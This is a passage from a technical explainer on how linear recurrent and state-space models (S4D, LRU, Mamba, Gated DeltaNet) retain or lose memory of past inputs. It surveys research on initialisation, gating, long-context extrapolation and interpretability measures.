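Bordelon and colleagues assume unlimited data. With limited data, a distant input's faint influence may be indistinguishable from noise. Livi (2026), in *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning*, draws on a companion paper to give the number of samples needed to detect a dependence at lag j in gated recurrent networks. This number grows as a^(-κj) if the input's influence on the gradient fades as a^j, and as j^(κβ) if the influence fades as j^(-β). The exponent κ is 2 for Gaussian noise and larger for noise with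 more extreme values. Ignoring constant factors, the numbers of samples needed under Gaussian noise are as follows.

| Lag | Influence fades as 0.9^j | Influence fades as 1/j |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 100 |
| 50 | 38,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 1.4 billion | 10,000 |

Detecting a lag coefficient of size L in a linear recurrence with white-noise inputs also takes a number of outputs proportional to 1/L^2.

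In Livi's theory, how memory fades depends on training as well as architecture. Large random fluctuations in the updates can give a few neurons very long time scales. In the experiments, a network with trainable gates developed a broad range of time scales and its memory faded slowly, while the memory of a network with frozen gates faded exponentially even when Livi added such fluctuations.

### Beyond the training length

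Training on sequences of k steps constrains only the coefficients at lags 0 to k - 1. In a wide recurrence, the coefficients at later lags keep their random starting values because no training step affects them. In a network of ordinary width, training also changes these coefficients, and their final values are not obvious.

Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, studied the simplest case, a target that depends only on the current input, so the correct filter is zero at every lag from 1 onwards. If the training length k is larger than the number of states n, a perfect fit at that length guarantees a perfect fit at all lengths. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, A^n is a linear combination of lower powers of A, so if the first n coefficients from lag 1 onwards are zero, all later ones are too.

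This guarantee fails when n is at least k. Suppose the state has five entries, and A moves each entry down one place and returns the last to the top. B writes to the first place and C reads from it. Each input then reappears at the output every five steps, so the coefficients are 1 at lags 0, 5, 10 and so on, and zero elsewhere. If the task is to output the current input, the layer makes no errors on five-step sequences. At the sixth step it adds the first input to the output, and no amount of five-step training data would reveal the error.

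Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that gradient descent avoids such solutions from certain starting points. Suppose that A starts symmetric, that B is the transpose of C, that k is at least 3, and that the target is a positive multiple of the current input. Gradient descent preserves both symmetries. The filter can then be written as

L_j = u_1^2 λ_1^j + u_2^2 λ_2^j + ... + u_n^2 λ_n^j

where λ_i are the eigenvalues of A and u_i are the entries of B in the coordinates that make A diagonal. At lag 2, no term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is. Each mode must therefore have either λ_i = 0 or u_i = 0, and every coefficient after lag 0 vanishes. The cyclic shift escapes this argument because its matrix is not symmetric.

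The theorem assumes that training reaches exactly zero error. A symmetric network with a tiny training error can still fail badly on longer sequences. For example, a mode with eigenvalue 2 and u_i^2 = 0.001 contributes only 0.002 at lag 1 and 0.004 at lag 2, which would barely change the error on three-step training sequences. At lag 20, it contributes 1,049.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues trained networks with 30 states on five-step sequences, using ordinary random initialization and the Adam optimizer. The linear recurrences and two types of gated network remained accurate on sequences of up to 15 steps. When the researchers deliberately trained the same models on wrong values at later steps, the models fitted the five-step data but failed on longer sequences, so they were able to represent solutions that do not extrapolate.

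In the linear networks, A kept non-zero eigenvalues, but B and C had almost no component along the corresponding modes. Training itself can therefore produce modes that are invisible in the filter.

The models also extrapolated when the target came from a recurrence with three states. This is harder to explain in the wide limit, where coefficients beyond lag 4 would stay at their starting values. But if the target's filter was nearly zero beyond lag 4, small starting values would give a similar result. A target with substantial coefficients at long lags would be a stronger test.

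Proca and colleagues give an example of such a target. They trained networks on four-step sequences to output either the sum or the mean of the inputs, and tested them on up to 100 steps. For the sum, the network learns b = 1 and ca = 1, which is correct at any length. For the mean, it learns b = 1 and ca = 1/4, which is correct only at four steps. On 100 steps, that network outputs 25 times the mean.

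## Starting values and designs that favour longer lags

So far, the preference for short lags has appeared in dense random transition matrices with a small starting variance and in small networks that start from small weights. Most state-space models instead use a diagonal transition matrix whose eigenvalues start close to the unit circle. Whether the preference also holds for them depends on the tangent kernel of a diagonal recurrence, which can be derived in a few lines.

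### Gradient descent on a diagonal recurrence

Suppose A is diagonal with real eigenvalues a_i, and let b_i and c_i be the entries of B and C. With one input and one output, the filter is

L_j = c_1 b_1 a_1^j + c_2 b_2 a_2^j + ... + c_n b_n a_n^j

The derivative of L_j is b_i a_i^j with respect to c_i, c_i a_i^j with respect to b_i, and j b_i c_i a_i^(j-1) with respect to a_i. Multiplying the derivatives at lag j by those at lag k and adding them up gives the tangent kernel between the two lags:

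K_jk = sum over i of (b_i^2 + c_i^2) a_i^(j+k) + b_i^2 c_i^2 j k a_i^(j+k-2)

A gradient step that corrects an error at lag k changes L_j in proportion to K_jk. In the wide dense recurrence, K_jk is zero unless j = k. Here, if all the eigenvalues are positive, no term in K_jk is negative, so adding modes cannot cancel the interaction between lags. If the eigenvalues come in pairs a and -a with weights of equal size, the terms cancel whenever j + k is odd. Even lags then learn separately from odd ones, but lags within each group still interact.

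For a single mode, the kernel of a lag with itself reduces to the one-state learning speed from the previous section. With b = c = 1, it takes these values.

| Lag | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 15 | 85 |
| 100 | 2 × 10^-56 | 0.000009 | 1,370 |
| 300 | about 10^-175 | 4 × 10^-23 | 221 |

The mode at 0.5 strongly favours short lags. The mode at 0.99 changes the coefficient at lag 100 almost 700 times as fast as the one at lag 0, and it changes coefficients fastest at lags near its time constant of 99.5 steps. So a linear recurrence can start out favouring long lags as easily as short ones.

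However, the long lags are not learned independently. At a = 0.99, a step on lag 100 that raises L_100 by 1 also raises L_99 by 1.00, L_50 by 0.83 and L_200 by 0.73. Almost all of this change comes from the update to the eigenvalue.

### Sensitivity near the unit circle

Such high speeds make training fragile. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, analyse the scalar recurrence h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t and ask how much the state changes when a changes. For white noise with variance 1, the mean squared derivative of the state with respect to a is

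(1 + a^2)/(1 - a^2)^3

This equals the sum of j^2 a^(2j-2) over all lags j, which is the eigenvalue's share of the speeds in the table above. The sum grows about a thousandfold each time the gap between a and 1 shrinks tenfold.

| a | Mean square of the state | Mean squared derivative | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 264 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 251,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 250 million | 0.50 |

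The recurrence applies the same eigenvalue at every step, so the effects of a small change in it add up, and they add up over more steps when the memory is longer. The error surface therefore becomes extremely steep, even though every power of a stays below 1 and no gradient has to explode in the usual sense. This steepness limits the learning rate, as it did for the slow mode in the integration task. If only a is trained, the limit is 0.008 at a = 0.9 and 0.000008 at a = 0.99. Correlated inputs make the surface even steeper. If inputs k steps apart have correlation 0.9^k, the derivative at a = 0.99 rises from 251,000 to 4.7 million.

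In a dense recurrence, each entry of A usually affects every eigenvalue, so the sensitivity spreads over all the entries. A diagonal recurrence confines it to n numbers, and a designer can correct each of them separately. Zucchet and Orvieto describe two corrections. The first multiplies the input by the square root of 1 - a^2, which holds the mean square of the state at 1 for white noise. The second stores a number ν instead of the eigenvalue and computes

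a = exp(-exp(ν))

The time constant is then exp(-ν), so changing ν by 0.1 changes the time constant by about 10%, whether it is ten steps or ten thousand. The last column of the table shows the mean squared derivative with respect to ν when both corrections apply and training treats the input scale as fixed.

These formulas work for white-noise inputs. When inputs k steps apart have correlation 0.9^k, the corrected value at a = 0.99 is about 9. With a constant input it is 197, and it keeps growing as a approaches 1. For complex eigenvalues, the sensitivity to their angle also explodes near the unit circle. Keeping it steady requires a representation of the angle that depends on the eigenvalue's magnitude, and Zucchet and Orvieto found that this hurts learning.

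Other designs also change what gradient descent updates. StableSSM, by Wang and Li, uses reparameterizations that make stable recurrences easier to optimize, according to Song. Reparameterizing the eigenvalues changes how fast training reaches a filter, but the filter is still a sum of fading exponentials, so the same limits apply to what n modes can approximate. HOPE, which Song describes as a parameterization in Hankel coordinates, does not train eigenvalues. If gradient descent updates the lag coefficients in the Hankel matrix directly, each has a scale factor of 1, as in the unscaled convolution, and no long chain of multiplications magnifies small changes. The layer then needs a parameter for every lag it learns. To generate text with a small state, it must also recover a recurrence from the learned coefficients.

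### Where the eigenvalues start

HiPPO's state holds a polynomial approximation to the past, and a weighting function determines which lags it approximates accurately. As Goffinet and colleagues explain, a uniform weighting treats all positions in a fixed window equally, while an exponential one gradually discounts the distant past. A read-out from this state can form any filter that is a low-degree polynomial times the weighting function, so the layer has smooth, long filters available before training.

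S4D-Lin is a simpler descendant with a diagonal A. State-space models usually describe a mode by a continuous rate w and a step size Δ, with a = exp(wΔ). S4D-Lin uses the rates -1/2 + iπs for whole numbers s, which gives

a_s = e^(-Δ/2) e^(iπsΔ)

With Δ = 1/K, these are the near-optimal eigenvalues for a delay of K steps. Their effect on training is easiest to calculate when only the read-out learns and every entry of B is 1. The kernel between lags j and k is then

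e^(-(j+k)/(2K)) × sum over s of cos(πs(j - k)/K)

For K = 1,000 and 101 modes, the coefficient at lag 1,000 learns 0.37 times as fast as the one at lag 0, so the preference for short lags is mild compared with those in the first table. The cosines add up for neighbouring lags and first cancel when the lags are 20 apart. An S4D-Lin layer therefore learns long lags in blurred groups about two dozen steps wide, which is also the width of the peak in the best filter such a state can form.

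François and colleagues tested this initialisation on an artificial task that required recalling a single value from 1,300 steps earlier in a correlated random sequence, using 128 states. Evenly spaced angles worked better than random ones, and the advantage grew with the correlation. In a second test, with a delay of 2,000 steps, the layer did best when K matched the delay but still worked when K was far off. This is useful because the designer rarely knows the relevant lag in advance.

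The Linear Recurrent Unit, from Orvieto and colleagues, draws its eigenvalues at random from a ring just inside the unit circle and uses both corrections described above. The angles of the eigenvalues matter as well as their size. When the angles are drawn from the full circle, most modes oscillate many times over a long sequence, which Orvieto and colleagues argue biases the network towards spurious features. They restricted the angles to between 0 and π/10, so that no mode completes a cycle in fewer than 20 steps. The network then reached 94.2% on Path-X, where their plain linear recurrences had done no better than guessing. This was level with the best state-space models of 2023. With the restricted angles but without the input scaling, the network could not learn the task. The restriction means that the layer starts without fast oscillations, which is probably harmless when the relevant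 structure in the data is smooth.

### Matching the start to the inputs

Setting Δ to 1 divided by the sequence length T is a common rule of thumb. Liu and Li (2024), in *Autocorrelation Matters*, show that the right step size depends on how the inputs are correlated. The input enters each mode multiplied by roughly Δ. For m modes with random read-out weights, they prove that the mean square of the final output is at most

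Δ^2 m^2 T λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of correlations between the inputs at different steps. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, λ_max is 1, and the output stays bounded when Δ shrinks as 1/√T. If the sequence is constant, λ_max is T, and Δ must shrink as 1/T. The reason is that T independent numbers add up to a total of about √T, whereas T identical ones add up to T. For 10,000 steps, the two rules give 0.01 and 0.0001. When Liu and Li read images pixel by pixel, λ_max grew almost in proportion to the length, so for that kind of data the usual 1/T is right.

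The bound holds even if the real part of the rates is zero. The eigenvalues then lie on the unit circle, and the modes never fade. Liu and Li measured the size of the output before training. With the usual real part of -0.5, it stayed steady for every step-size rule they tried. With a real part of zero, it stayed steady on images only if Δ shrank as 1/T, and on three of four artificial processes if Δ shrank as T^-0.75. Undamped modes mitigate the curse of memory, but the sequence length must be known in advance, because their state can keep growing on longer inputs. For tasks with two sequence lengths, Liu and Li suggest doubling the number of channels and setting up half of them for each length.

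They also prove that training converges faster when the imaginary parts of the rates are far apart. But if the target filter mixes two nearly equal frequencies, a good approximation needs closely spaced modes, which train slowly.

### Spreading the time constants

A layer for text has no single delay to aim at. Cao (2026), in *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*, derives a spacing rule from two assumptions: that correlations in text fall as a power of the distance, and that every doubling of the context adds about the same amount of useful information. Each doubling should then get the same number of modes, so the time constants should form a geometric series from 1 step up to the sequence length. Early in a sequence, many of those modes would be slower than the entire history so far. Cao therefore lets the series grow with the position t. Mode k of N has the time constant

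τ_k(t) = t^((N-k)/(N-1))

With five modes, the time constants are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 at position 16, and 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 at position 10,000. Cao calls the method PoST, for position-adaptive spectral tapering. It stores the positive gaps between the logarithms of neighbouring decay rates, so training can stretch the series but can't change its order. The state stays the same size, and the running time rises by less than 1%.

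Because the decay depends on position, the layer no longer has a single filter. The slowest mode multiplies its state by about e^(-1/t) at step t, and the product of these factors shrinks an input from position u to about u/t of its original strength by position t. An input from position 100 therefore has about a tenth of its strength left at position 1,000. Cao's formula for the response gives 0.41 because it applies the current rate to the whole history, but Cao restricts the formula to lags much shorter than t.

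The theoretical case for geometric spacing is stronger against even spacing than against random spacing. For matching a power law up to lag T with N modes, Cao gives an error that falls as e^(-cN/log T) for geometric spacing, as e^(-cN/√T) for evenly spaced rates like those in Mamba-2's starting values, and as e^(-cN/log N) for random ones, with a different constant c in each case. At T = 2,048, log T is 7.6 and √T is 45, so even spacing is clearly worse unless the constants differ greatly. But log N exceeds log T only when a layer has more modes than the sequence has steps, so for layers of realistic size the bounds do not show that random spacing is worse.

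Cao tested the method on five architectures. In the associative recall task, a model reads a list of key-value pairs and must return the value for each key. Cao trained two-layer models on sequences of 512 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, with up to 1,024 pairs. Cao also trained language models on 2,048-token sequences of web text and tested them on seven standard benchmarks and on finding sentences hidden in long passages. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, without and with PoST. The recall scores are for the middle of three state sizes.

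| Model | Associative recall | Seven benchmarks | Hidden sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 180 million parameters | 59.4 → 64.2 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 6.3 → 18.8 |
| RWKV-7, 180 million | 72.4 → 81.6 | 39.8 → 40.6 | 25.5 → 25.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 180 million | 67.2 → 82.1 | 39.1 → 39.8 | 28.9 → 29.8 |
| Mamba-2, 440 million | | 42.2 → 42.5 | 24.4 → 28.0 |

The gains on recall are substantial, though Cao picked each model's checkpoint by its total accuracy on the test lengths. RetNet, which has fixed decay rates, improved most, from 42.3% to 66.4%. On the standard benchmarks, the gains are at most 0.8 points, small enough that different random starting weights could explain them.

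Only Mamba-2 clearly improved at finding hidden sentences. The smaller Mamba-2 found a single sentence in 1,024 tokens 95.6% of the time, up from 44.0%. Cao's explanation is that most time constants in the trained Mamba-2 baseline had bunched at short values, whereas RWKV-7 already starts with a broad spread. However, Cao's Mamba-2 variant also starts with a fixed step size of 0.05, while the baseline draws it at random, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this change from the effects of the spacing or the position rule.

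The evidence is also weakest on long inputs, where a longer memory should help most. At 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, the larger Mamba-2 did worse with PoST on five of the six versions of the test. On the easiest version, its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.2%.

### Skipping steps with dilated recurrences

In all these designs, an input at lag 1,000 still passes through A a thousand times. A dilated recurrence shortens the route. It stacks several layers, and layer l connects its state to its own state 2^(l-1) steps earlier, so the links span 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In the linear version with one mode per layer, the layers above the first compute

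h_t^(l) = h_t^(l-1) + a h_{t-2^(l-1)}^(l)

where the raised l is the layer's number. To reach lag 1,000, an input can take jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps, which multiply it by a only six times. With a = 0.9, this route alone contributes 0.53 to the coefficient. An ordinary recurrence with the same a would leave about 10^-46.

Ayub, Aboussalah and Hibat-Allah (2026), in *Geometry-Induced Long-Range Correlations in Recurrent Neural Network Quantum States*, turn this into a proof. The smallest number of jumps that reaches lag j is the number of ones in j written in binary, which is at most log_2 j + 1. With a between 0 and 1, the coefficient at lag j is therefore at least

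a × a^(log_2 j) = a × j^(log_2 a)

This is a power law, with exponent -0.15 for a = 0.9 and -1 for a = 0.5. The proof requires that all layers share the same decay rates and that the products of the input and output weights are positive, so that modes cannot cancel.

The full coefficient is the sum over all routes, and it rises and falls unevenly with lag. For a = 0.5, the coefficients at lags 0 to 8 are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.94, 0.47, 0.61, 0.30 and 1.09. With enough layers, they average 0.59 over lags 8 to 15 and again over lags 16 to 31, so this filter does not fade on average. That complicates the second result of Ayub and colleagues, a power-law bound on the correlations in sequences the network generates. They derive it from an approximation that holds only if the past has a weak total influence on the next value. At a = 0.5, the sum of the coefficients grows in proportion to the sequence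 length, so the output weights would have to shrink as sequences get longer to keep that influence weak.

Dilation also needs a large state. Layer l must store its last 2^(l-1) states, so ten layers, enough for about 1,000 steps, store 1,023 numbers per mode. This is about as many numbers as there are inputs, whereas a sum of exponentials can follow a smooth power law over the same range with thirteen modes. Dilation does save computation, which grows as T log T for T steps, compared with T^2 for attention. It still needs eigenvalues near the unit circle. When seven layers with a = 0.5 are rewritten as a single recurrence, the slowest mode has an eigenvalue of 0.989 and a time constant of 92 steps. Beyond that, the filter fades exponentially unless more layers are added.

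Ayub and colleagues tested dilated networks on chains of quantum spins. The network generates the spins one after another, and training lowers the energy of the resulting quantum state. In a chain of 100 spins at a critical point, theory predicts that the correlation between two spins falls as the distance to the power -0.25. Networks with one to three layers did not produce a power law, while those with four or more produced one with the predicted exponent. On a second chain, of 64 spins, a six-layer network came within 0.004% of the lowest possible energy, while training a single-layer network was unstable. These networks used nonlinear gated units, which the proof does not cover, and each result comes from a single random seed.

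## Recurrences whose coefficients change with the input

Mamba, gated linear recurrences and linear attention compute some or all of their matrices from the input, so the same layer can forget almost everything at one token and nothing at the next. With A_t, B_t and C_t for the matrices at step t, the recurrence is

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Substituting the state equation into itself works as before, except that each step multiplies the old state by a different matrix:

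y_t = sum over s from 0 to t of C_t (A_t A_{t-1} ... A_{s+1}) B_s x_s

When the matrices change with the input, the output is still a weighted sum of past inputs. The weight on input s in output t is W_{t,s} = C_t A_t ... A_{s+1} B_s, which depends on both positions and on the tokens between them. If the matrices stay the same, the weight reduces to C A^(t-s) B.

| | x_0 | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
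| y_0 | C_0 B_0 | 0 | 0 |
| y_1 | C_1 A_1 B_0 | C_1 B_1 | 0 |
| y_2 | C_2 A_2 A_1 B_0 | C_2 A_2 B_1 | C_2 B_2 |

The diagonals of this triangular matrix are no longer constant, so the layer does not compute a convolution. Each output has its own lag profile, which depends on the input sequence.

Eigenvalues also become less informative. A scalar recurrence with decay 0.9 and B = C = 1 has the weights 0.9^(t-s). A recurrence without decay, A_t = 1, has the same weights if B_s = 0.9^(-s) and C_t = 0.9^t. Rochau proves that every recurrence with invertible transition matrices is equivalent to one without decay, whose B and C may depend on the whole earlier input.

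A recurrence can be unstable even when every transition matrix has only zero eigenvalues. For example, if A_1 has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and A_2 has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), alternating them multiplies part of the state by 4 every two steps. This cannot happen if all the transition matrices are diagonal in the same coordinates, as in Mamba. Rochau shows that such coordinates exist exactly when each matrix is diagonalizable and every pair commutes. The matrices in the DeltaNet and RWKV-7 families generally do not meet both conditions.

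### Holding an input by stopping the clock

In a recurrence with one state, B = C = 1 and a decay of 0.9, an input from 50 steps back has a weight of 0.9^50, or about 0.005. If a gate sets the decay to 1 on all 50 steps after the input, the input's weight is 1. If the gate does so on only 40 of them, the weight is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

A decay of 1 is not enough to recover the old input, because the layer also adds the 50 later inputs to the state. Mamba avoids this by controlling forgetting and writing with the same number, the timestep Δ_t, which each channel computes from the current token. A mode with decay rate λ has

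A_t = exp(-λ Δ_t)

and its B_t is proportional to Δ_t. When Δ_t is zero, the state keeps its old value and ignores the new token. A single state can therefore hold one input exactly for any number of steps, whereas a fixed recurrence needs K + 1 states for an exact delay of K steps. The saving applies only to the inputs the gates select. A layer that has to return every input K steps later still needs to store all of them.

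In Mamba, the product of decays simplifies to

exp(-λ (Δ_{s+1} + ... + Δ_t))

so the sum of the timesteps takes the place of the lag. With λ = 1 and Δ = 0.105, each step multiplies the state by 0.9. If Δ is a hundredth of that on the 50 steps after an input, 95% of the input remains.

Linear attention has the same general form. Each token supplies a key vector k, a value vector v and a query vector q. The state is a matrix S to which each token adds v k^T, and the output is S q, so the weight on an earlier value is the inner product of its key with the current query. Because the transition is the identity, this weight does not decay with the token's distance.

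Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models, adds two kinds of forgetting. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, give its update as

S_t = α_t S_{t-1} (I - β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

The gate α_t, between 0 and 1, multiplies the whole state of one attention-like unit, called a head. The β_t term erases what the state holds under the current key. If α_t = β_t = 1 and keys have length 1, a second token with the same key completely replaces the old value, while a token with a perpendicular key leaves it unchanged. The weight of an old token therefore depends on the keys that follow it as well as on the gates, and the product of the gates is only an upper limit on how much of the old value survives.

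### Extracting an attention matrix from Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, used the weights W_{t,s} to look inside trained models. They pointed out that these weights play the same role as a Transformer's attention weights, which measure how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. To extract them, one runs the model on a text or image, records A_t, B_t and C_t in every channel, and multiplies them to get W_{t,s}. C_t corresponds to the query and B_s to the key, while the product of decays has no counterpart in ordinary attention. The weights can be negative and do not add up to 1, because Mamba has no softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions.

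A layer has one such matrix per channel. The smallest Vision Mamba, an image model, has 384 channels per layer, compared with 3 attention heads in a similar Transformer, so people usually look at averages.

Ali and colleagues compared matrices from a 130-million-parameter Mamba and a similar Transformer on the first 64 tokens of a text. In both models, links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. They also adapted two methods for explaining Transformers. Rollout multiplies the averaged matrices of successive layers to trace each input's influence through the network. Attribution also uses the gradient for a particular class.

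To test the explanations, they blacked out image pixels step by step and measured how accurately the model still classified the images. Accuracy should fall quickly if the most relevant pixels are removed first and slowly if the least relevant are removed first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, in per cent, as pixel removal goes from 10% to 90%.

| Explanation | Most relevant first: Mamba | Most relevant first: Transformer | Least relevant first: Mamba | Least relevant first: Transformer |
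|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 17.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 48.1 |

The Mamba weights carry information about relevance, because the areas for the two removal orders differ by 17 to 23 points and would be about the same otherwise. Mamba scores lower in five of the six comparisons, but Ali and colleagues suspect that it is more sensitive to blacked-out patches, so the table doesn't show which model is easier to explain.

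The extracted matrix also covers only the recurrence, whereas a Mamba block applies a short convolution before it and multiplies its output by another gate afterwards. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include most of these parts in the matrix and extend the method to RWKV and other gated recurrent networks.

### Why the weights are not a causal account

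For a fixed recurrence, the weight on an input determines exactly how much the output changes when that input changes. This no longer holds when the weights depend on the input.

In the scalar recurrence h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + x_t with the gate a_t = 1/(1 + x_t^2), suppose the inputs are 10, 1 and 0. The gate is 0.5 at the second input and 1 at the third, so the last output is 0.5 × 10 + 1 + 0 = 6. Raising the second input by 0.1 lowers its gate to 0.452, and the last output falls to 5.62, even though the weight on that input is 1 and the output would rise by 0.1 if the gate stayed fixed.

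In an extreme case, a separator token has a value of 0 and sets the decay to 0. The matrix then gives every earlier token a weight of 0 and shows no contribution from the separator, even though the earlier tokens would have reached the output without it.

The matrix correctly divides up the output for one input with the gates held fixed, but it does not predict what happens if a token changes and the gates respond. A derivative, such as the one in Temporal Range, includes the gates' response, but only for small changes. In deeper layers, each position already mixes information from several tokens, so a large weight on position s need not mean that token s itself matters. Ali and colleagues mention the 2019 paper "Attention is not Explanation", which raised similar doubts about Transformers, and reply that researchers still find attention weights useful for explaining those models. The pixel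 tests support that modest claim because they measure the effect of removing inputs.

### Effective state size

A different approach asks how much information about the past the layer uses at each moment, without asking which tokens it came from. Pick a boundary just before step i. Any effect that earlier inputs have on later outputs must pass through the state h_{i-1}. The relevant part of the weight matrix is therefore the block whose columns are the inputs before the boundary and whose rows are the outputs from step i onwards. Each entry splits into two factors,

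W_{t,s} = (C_t A_t ... A_i)(A_{i-1} ... A_{s+1} B_s)

so, as with the Hankel matrix, the rank of the block is at most the number of states n. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, call this rank the effective state size. If the weights don't depend on the input, it is exactly the smallest state with which a recurrence can cross that boundary.

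In a fixed recurrence, the entry is L_{t-s}, so the block is a section of the Hankel matrix without L_0 and with its columns in reverse order. Effective state size thus extends Hankel rank to weights that vary over time, with a value at every step of a gated layer instead of one for the whole filter. In a layer with one state, the effective state size is 1 while the state carries an old input and drops to 0 when the gate clears it.

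If the weights depend on the input, the rank is only a lower bound on the state the layer needs. Suppose a layer reads two numbers and then a query that selects one of them. For any one query, the output uses only one number and the block has rank 1. But the query arrives last, so the state has to hold both numbers, including the one that the rank for that sequence does not count.

In practice, rounding errors give almost every matrix full rank, so Parnichkun and colleagues compute an effective rank from the singular values in two ways. The first counts the singular values above a chosen tolerance. The second divides them by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy of the result. For the singular values 1, 1 and 0.01, the first gives 2 with a tolerance of 0.1, and the second gives 2.06.

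They trained small models on associative recall of key-value pairs with several queries. The four types of layer were softmax attention, linear attention, linear attention with a fixed decay, and linear attention with an input-dependent decay. Across models and task sizes, the effective state size per stored pair predicted accuracy much better than the nominal state size did.

The measure also separates two kinds of failure. Models with only 8 states used nearly all of them and got worse as the number of pairs grew, so more states would help. Some models with more states failed on 128 pairs while leaving much of their state unused, so they need better training. The second failure occurred in the two layers with decay but not in plain linear attention. The finding is a correlation, so it does not show that raising the effective state size would by itself improve accuracy.

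In another test, Parnichkun and colleagues compressed trained gated layers of 256 states into smaller ones. Layers with a higher effective state size lost more when compressed, at every size tested. Fixed filters behave similarly under compression.

In the language model Falcon Mamba 7B, the effective state size dips whenever a separator token ends a segment, as expected if the model discards the finished segment. Parnichkun and colleagues also trained four models of a billion parameters, each with a different type of layer. Softmax attention showed the clearest dips, followed by input-dependent decay and then fixed decay, while plain linear attention showed none. The first three had similar average prediction error, but their error on repeated pairs of words, which tests recall from the text, followed the same order. With four models, this ranking is suggestive at best.

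### How far trained Mamba models reach

In principle, a gate can hold an input indefinitely. Researchers have tested trained models on inputs longer than those used in training to measure whether the models do this.

In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) used the sizes of the last output's extracted weights to calculate its mean lag. They trained language models with 80 million parameters on several context lengths and averaged the mean lag over all channels, all layers and 100 test texts. It grew much more slowly than the length of the test input, so the share of the context that the models used fell sharply.

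A model with 130 million parameters was trained to find a passkey in texts of 2,000 tokens. At that length, the weight matrix of one deep layer was dense. At 16,000 tokens, the weights linking the end of the text to its beginning had vanished. Ben-Kish and colleagues traced this to the sum of the timesteps, which grew in proportion to the length in most layers. In layers 16 and 17, which had the longest reach, the sum started small and then grew exponentially. The average timestep in these layers must therefore have risen on long inputs, so the layers forgot faster when the task required longer memory.

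Even if the average timestep stays constant, a mode that keeps 5% of the first token after 2,000 steps keeps only about 4 × 10^-11 of it after 16,000 steps.

Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LongMamba*, measured how far back individual channels reach in a Mamba with the same number of parameters and the same training length, counting an input as within reach if its weight exceeded 0.001. Of five sampled channels, three reached back only a short distance and two covered the full 2,000 tokens. On an input of 16,000 tokens, the reach of those two did not grow to match.

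Their fix sets the decay to 1 and the write to 0 in the long-reach channels on every token whose timestep falls below a threshold. This is the gate from the scalar example, applied from outside. The threshold depends on the input length, so that each channel's total decay matches its total decay in training. The fix requires no retraining. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on LongBench-E, which contains practical long-text tasks, and RULER, which contains artificial retrieval and reasoning tasks. Zamba2 combines Mamba layers with attention.

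| Test | Model | Original | DeciMamba | LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-E | Mamba-1.4B | 8.4 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| LongBench-E | Mamba2-1.3B | 8.2 | | 17.3 |
| LongBench-E | Zamba2-1.2B | 11.4 | | 17.8 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Zamba2-1.2B | 7.0 | | 31.6 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | Zamba2-1.2B | 2.7 | | 13.8 |

These gains are good evidence that decay limited the models, because the method changes little else. The RULER results are a less biased test, since Ye and colleagues chose their settings on LongBench-E. Accuracy remained low, so decay is not the only obstacle for models of this size.

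Ye and colleagues call the long-reach channels "global", a term that needs some caution. For Mamba-1.4B, they count a channel as global if more than 10^-30 of the state survives the training length. At a constant decay rate over 2,000 tokens, that allows a half-life of only 20 tokens.

### When a gate fails to hold

Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, gives a condition under which Mamba forgets exponentially despite its gates. To carry an input across a long interval, the model needs a run of steps with timesteps near zero, which Horbatko calls a preserve corridor. The corridor fails if, for some positive number c, every relevant pair of positions s < t satisfies

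Δ_{s+1} + ... + Δ_t ≥ c (t - s)

In that case the decay factor is at most exp(-λ c (t - s)). With λ = 1 and c = 0.01, an average step keeps 99% of the state, but only 0.005% of the input remains after 1,000 steps. Long memory thus requires the average timestep to shrink as the lag grows.

This condition is weaker than Song's assumption of a fixed contraction per step, which makes the influence of an input fade exponentially regardless of the gate values. A Mamba layer that occasionally freezes can violate Song's assumption, but the influence of its inputs can still fade exponentially if it freezes rarely enough.

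Horbatko expects Mamba to fail when relevant and irrelevant tokens look alike to the layer, because the gate cannot distinguish which to ignore. This explains how Mamba can fail, but not how often trained models meet the condition. The rising timesteps in DeciMamba are closer to direct evidence. The Sessa architecture is a proposed alternative to Mamba that places attention inside the recurrent loop.

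### Timesteps and human reading

The timesteps also follow the structure of language. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) compared them with two sets of reading data. In one, 181 people read ten stories totaling 10,245 words, pressing a key to reveal each word. In the other, eye trackers recorded the eye movements of 180 people reading 30 news articles. For each layer of two Mamba models, the researchers averaged the timestep over channels and used the average to predict how long people spent on each word, allowing for delayed effects of the two preceding words.

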